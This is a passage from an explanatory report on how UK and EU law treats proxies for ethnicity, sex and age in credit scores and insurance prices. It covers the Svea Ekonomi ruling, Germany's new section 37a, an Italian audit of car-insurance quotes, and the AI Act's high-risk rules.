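
Under the guidance, one example of a company failing to act in good faith is using biased algorithms that lead to "systematically worse" outcomes for some groups, unless the company can objectively justify the difference. The guidance permits risk-based pricing, but a company must be able to show the FCA that each group receives fair value, meaning a price that is reasonable relative to the benefits. If a product fails this test, the company may have to change the price, withdraw the product or compensate customers.

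Fair value resembles actuarial fairness, so an insurer that looked only at claims paid per pound of premium could miss the same proxies. The Duty does not replace the Equality Act, so the insurer would still have to justify its prices under section 19.

Before its 2025 study, the FCA asked major car insurers how they made sure their prices did not discriminate unlawfully. The insurers described their checks, and the FCA saw no sign of unlawful discrimination in their answers. In the study, the FCA tested prices independently.

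The FCA is now revising the guidance. Its *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, proposes to exclude most business with customers outside the UK and reduce the burden on wholesale firms. It would also change what companies must monitor and report to their boards. The FCA does not expect the changes to materially affect groups with protected characteristics, and plans to make any new rules in early 2027.

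### Monitoring without ethnicity data

British insurers generally do not record their customers' ethnicity, which makes it hard to check for unequal outcomes. Companies told Cook and Mendes da Costa that customers might refuse to answer if they thought their answer could affect their premium. The companies also worried about their reputations and about data protection law. Ethnicity is special category data, so a company needs a lawful basis for using it and must also meet a separate legal condition.

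The FCA does not require companies to start collecting this information. It expects companies that already have the data to use it for monitoring where possible. Others can interview customers, work with consumer groups or, in some circumstances, estimate ethnicity from names and postcodes.

Estimates that rely on labelling individuals by race or ethnicity can mislead when prices also depend on where people live, as Xin and colleagues found in North Carolina. The FCA compared areas instead of labelling individuals, so it could not measure the average price gap between white and minority ethnic drivers.

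Cook and Mendes da Costa suggested that independent intermediaries might hold demographic data and run the checks for insurers, much as Zhang and colleagues proposed for calculating prices. No such system was available in Britain in early 2023. Cook and Mendes da Costa also reported that insurers feared a "first-mover" disadvantage, in which a company that looked for a racial gap and told the regulator about it could face consequences that competitors that had not looked would avoid.

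### No ban on postcodes and no prescribed model

No British regulator appears to require insurers to remove postcode or to use a particular type of model. The FCA's guidance on the Consumer Duty concerns customer outcomes, and a company can use a complex algorithm if it can justify those outcomes. Cook and Mendes da Costa would also leave the choice of model to the insurer, which could either make its algorithm fully explainable or test whether claims and other costs explain the differences in its premiums.

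After the 2025 study, the FCA did not propose restricting postcodes. Reynolds argued that lower premiums in diverse areas would have to come from lower claims costs, which depend on the government and other organisations as well as insurers. Lower claims costs would help drivers in those areas if insurers passed on the savings, but an insurer could still use postcode as a proxy when dividing the remaining costs among its customers.

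## The European Union: residence and birthplace in credit scores and car insurance

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him, although neither its own records nor the credit register showed any missed payments. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the non-profit research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Svea never asked about his income and relied on a score that an outside company had calculated from his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence.

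### The Svea Ekonomi decision

The scoring company worked out how common bad credit records were in each population group and gave more points to groups where they were rarer. Women received more points than men, and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers. The applicant spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

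Suppose everyone starts with 100 points and loses one for each percentage point of people in their groups who have a bad record. If the figures are 10 per cent for men, 9 for Finnish speakers, 12 for people in their thirties and 10 for rural areas, a man in all four groups scores 59, even if his own record is spotless. If the pass mark is 62 and only 6 per cent of women have a bad record, a woman who matches him in every other way passes with 63.

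Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against Svea on 21 March 2018. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. Svea had argued that its method was a proportionate means to an acceptable aim. The tribunal agreed that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that the check must concern the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets. A lender could not base its decision solely on how other people with similar characteristics had behaved.

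Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the tribunal also considered each variable. EU law already barred sex as an actuarial factor in financial services. Scoring by mother tongue would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, and no compelling argument justified that. Age might be acceptable when assessing young people, but not as Svea had used it. Svea had offered no proof that general data about the area where someone lives show anything about that person's ability to repay.

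Residence was the only one of the four variables that was neutral on its face. The tribunal rejected it for lack of evidence, so the decision leaves open whether a lender could use postcodes if it showed that they predict default. The ombudsman warned, in a statement reported by the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, that scoring by residence could allow indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, which is closer to the usual argument about proxies.

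Taken literally, the tribunal's objection to judging people by the behaviour of others would rule out most credit scoring. Lenders can use even missed payments to predict default only because other people who missed payments later defaulted, though a payment record does describe the applicant's own behaviour. AlgorithmWatch interprets the decision as allowing lenders to calculate a score without an individual's credit history, as long as they do not refuse credit on that score alone.

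The tribunal ordered Svea to stop and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if it disobeyed. MTV Uutiset reported that the company had half a year to comply. Svea said it would appeal but never did. The ombudsman believed that other lenders scored applicants in the same way, and the ombudsman planned to investigate them.

A year later, Finland's data protection ombudsman issued a separate order, described in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release republished by the European Data Protection Board. The ombudsman objected to Svea's fixed upper age limit because age alone does not show whether someone can pay. Svea also had to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the person who had complained.

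### Germany's ban on address data

Until November 2026, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act let companies use an applicant's address in a credit score as long as it was not the only information they used. A company could therefore comply by adding almost any second input. The parliamentary committee that rewrote the rule conceded that the old version could be circumvented and took too little account of the risk of discrimination (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

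A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had also made reform urgent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies to make important decisions about people solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency could avoid the rule because it did not itself refuse anyone credit, while the bank might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

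Germany replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. It uses the second exception to permit automated scoring, but companies may not calculate the score from:

- address data
- age, sex or name
- special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts

The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The committee expected the reform to affect only about a dozen companies.

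The ban removes the most obvious proxy for ethnic origin and prevents a model from inferring ethnic origin from names. But SCHUFA's data includes length of credit history, which partly tracked age in the Federal Reserve's study. A German agency can still use length of credit history if it predicts repayment, even though the agency is not allowed to use age itself.

The ban on account data may also rule out a less discriminatory alternative. In the example of the American effects test, a lender narrowed the racial gap in approvals by replacing ZIP codes with bank-account records. A German company that relied on section 37a could use neither kind of data. The committee chose to ban account data because payments reveal so much about private life. Separate rules still require lenders to consider income.

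In a submission on an earlier draft, the digital industry association Bitkom objected that the absolute ban on addresses and account data would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and harm consumers (Bitkom (2026)). The ban covers only the calculation of the score, and the committee wrote in its report that online shops may still compare addresses to detect fraud, which answers part of the objection.

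Its limited scope is a bigger weakness. On 26 November 2026, Germany's data protection authorities concluded in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that section 37a applies directly only to automated decisions and leaves the exceptions for contracts and consent in place. A bank whose staff really make the decisions could therefore still see a score that includes the applicant's address. The bank would need another legal basis for using the data, and the authorities expect it to take the reasons behind the bans into account.

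Members of the AfD, an opposition party, predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of forbidden data to get better terms. That is plausible, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a regulator could question whether someone who needs a loan has a real choice.

### Paired profiles in Italian car insurance

Researchers in Italy tested directly whether insurers used birthplace and sex. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, submitted 7,680 queries to a popular price comparison website in January 2024. They then compared pairs of imaginary drivers who differed in only one respect. For example, both might be 32-year-old married employees with the same car, mileage and claims class, one born in Milan and the other in Morocco.

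The researchers also submitted some identical profiles twice, to measure how much prices changed for no visible reason. They randomized the order of the queries so that a price update during the two weeks would not affect one group more than another. The table shows the differences in the cheapest quote each driver received.

| First driver compared with second | Pairs within €5 | Median difference | Average difference |
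|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, man | 89% | €0 | €4 |
| Born in Rome, born in Milan | 25% | €8 | €7 |
| Born in Naples, born in Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 |
| Born in China, born in Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco, born in Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 |
| Living in Naples, living in Milan | 31% | €147 | €367 |
| Identical drivers | 98% | €0 | €7 |

Birthplace clearly affected the price. The gaps were even wider in the average of the five cheapest quotes, where being born in Morocco added a median of €252. An earlier audit of the Italian market, published in 2021, found surcharges of up to €1,000 for drivers born in Laos. But some drivers born in Morocco got a cheaper quote than their counterparts born in Milan, so insurers do not all treat birthplace the same way.

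The average difference in quotes between women and men was smaller than between identical drivers, so neither sex had a systematic advantage. But quotes differed by more than €5 in 11 per cent of the pairs of a woman and a man, compared with 2 per cent of the identical pairs. Sex may therefore still affect some quotes, sometimes in women's favour and sometimes in men's. The cheapest quote can also change because an insurer declines to make an offer, and one company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco.

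The researchers changed only one answer on the form, as in the test of Upstart's loan offers, so they did not need claims data or estimates of anyone's ethnicity to show that insurers used birthplace.

However, the audit cannot detect proxies. If insurers stopped using sex but charged more for powerful cars, which men drive more often, men would pay more on average. The audit would still show no difference, because a man and a woman with the same car would get the same quote. The result for sex is therefore good evidence that most insurers do not use it directly, but not that they have stopped pricing it through proxies.

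The audit also found that drivers with no educational qualifications paid more than those with a master's degree, by a median of €99 across the five cheapest quotes. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education may be a proxy for age. But the drivers in each pair were the same age and insurers already charged for age directly, so education probably adds information other than age to their predictions.

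The study covers a single website and has no data on what insurers pay out. Rondina and colleagues point out that Milan had more road accidents and a higher death rate than Naples, but this does not show that Neapolitan drivers are overcharged, because premiums also depend on theft, fraud and the cost of injury claims.

### Sex and ethnic origin in EU equality law

Two EU directives cover discrimination in loans and insurance. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services. A 2004 directive does the same for sex. No comparable directive covers age in financial services, so the Finnish tribunal had to rely on national law for that part of its decision.

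The 2004 directive let countries permit different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining risk factor. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's goal of equal premiums. Insurers can no longer charge young women less on the grounds that women their age have fewer accidents.

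Guidelines that the European Commission issued after the judgment let insurers keep factors that correlate with sex if they are genuine risk factors in their own right. Insurers may charge more for a large engine, for example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This test closely resembles the one that the clothing-store variable fails. Insurers can run it more easily for sex than for ethnic origin, because they are far more likely to know their customers' sex.

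The leading case on neighbourhoods concerns electricity meters in Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The supplier, CHEZ, placed them six or seven metres up on poles in a district where most residents were Roma. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. CHEZ said it put the meters high up to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she suffered from the practice too.

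In 2015 the Court of Justice held that she could bring a claim under the Race Equality Directive, because the practice affected her along with her Roma neighbours. Britain later added a similar rule to its Equality Act. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, but said the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though other people also lived there. The company's apparent belief that Roma customers were mainly responsible for the tampering was relevant evidence.

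If the practice was not direct discrimination, it could still be indirect. CHEZ would then have to show that less harmful measures would not prevent tampering, and that the benefit outweighed the stigma for everyone in the district.

An insurer that raised prices in a Roma district because it expected Roma customers to claim more would therefore risk a finding of direct discrimination. It could not use claims statistics as a defence. If the insurer used the same formula to price every district, someone suing it would probably have to argue indirect discrimination instead, and the insurer could try to justify the formula, as it could in Britain.

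*Jyske Finans* (2017) makes the use of birthplace harder to challenge under this directive. A Danish lender had asked a car buyer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, reasoning that a person's country of birth does not by itself determine their ethnic origin. A claimant in Italy could argue that a surcharge for people born in Morocco affects a more specific group than the Danish rule did, but the outcome would be uncertain. EU motor insurance law also restricts surcharges based on nationality, but this may not cover birthplace, since an Italian citizen can have been born in Morocco.

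### What a credit agency must explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency did not have to describe every step of the calculation. It could, for instance, explain how much different data would have changed the result.

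If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

The German Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes a man who received a table of his past scores. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent in reports to the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The court said that listing types of data with ratings from "++" to "--" was not enough. Where the right to an explanation applies, SCHUFA must say how it arrives at those ratings and weights them, and must address obvious questions such as why the scores varied.

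The court nevertheless overturned the man's partial victory and sent the case back to Dresden. He has a right to this explanation only if a company relied heavily on his score in a decision that harmed him. Applicants can rarely find out how a bank reached its decision, so the court made this easier to prove. If a company received the score and made an adverse decision around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA must show otherwise.

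Section 37a now requires more than the GDPR does. On request, a company must disclose the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most influential criteria, the score's recipients, and the score's "Aussagekraft" (roughly, its informative value). The Federal Court of Justice had found no right to the "Aussagekraft" under the GDPR. It had also found the terms "Aussagekraft" and "most influential" too vague for a court order against SCHUFA. Both terms are now in the statute, so judges will have to define them more clearly.

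Like an American refusal notice, such an explanation would not reveal whether an input stood in for ethnic origin.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers many buy-now-pay-later loans that the old rules did not. Lenders must assess whether a borrower can repay, using relevant and accurate information on income, spending and other financial circumstances. The amount of information must be proportionate to the size and risk of the loan. A lender that copied Svea's method and never considered the applicant's finances would probably break this rule.

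Lenders may not use the special categories of data or information from social networks in this assessment. Germany has copied both bans into its civil code (Bundesgesetzblatt (2026)).

The directive also forbids lenders to discriminate against people legally resident in the EU because of their nationality or place of residence, or on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as ethnic origin, language, birth or age. The residence rule seems aimed mainly at lenders that turn away people from other EU countries, and it is unclear whether it covers differences between postcodes. Even if it does, lenders may offer different terms when objective criteria justify them, so a lender with good evidence that postcodes predict default would have a defence.

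If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights are broader than those in the GDPR because they also apply when an employee makes the final decision using a score.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI used to evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. It also classifies AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not list car or home insurance, so the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the systems that Rondina and colleagues audited.

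The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so people can oversee it. It must also examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act doesn't specify a statistical test or a maximum gap between groups. For credit and insurance systems, the developer checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

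Developers need some information on ethnic origin to check data for ethnic bias, but the GDPR usually makes this information difficult to use. The AI Act therefore permits developers to process such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This might allow a life insurer to calculate discrimination-free prices, which require such data. But the permission does not require customers to provide the data, and no court has ruled on how far "correcting" bias extends.

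Before using these systems, lenders and insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the systems could harm. People who suffer a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the date for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Until December 2027, someone who suspects a proxy in a European credit score has to rely on equality law, the GDPR and the new consumer credit rules.

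### Whether EU law requires an interpretable model

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The AI Act's closest requirement is that high-risk systems be transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A lender can meet this requirement with a model made of hundreds of decision trees if the developer supplies adequate information. The Court of Justice likewise required an understandable explanation but did not require the model to be a simple formula. Lenders may produce the explanation afterward with a second method, although such methods can disagree about which input mattered.

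Germany's section 37a creates more practical pressure to use simple models. A company with a scorecard can read the relative weights of its criteria from a table, while a company whose model combines many decision trees has to choose a method of calculating them and be ready to defend the result.

The AI Act may also give lenders an unintended reason to prefer simple models. It applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, and the Commission's guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods. It is not settled whether an ordinary logistic regression scorecard meets the definition. If it does not, a lender could avoid the duty to examine its data for bias by choosing a model that anyone can read, even if that model contained a proxy for ethnic origin.
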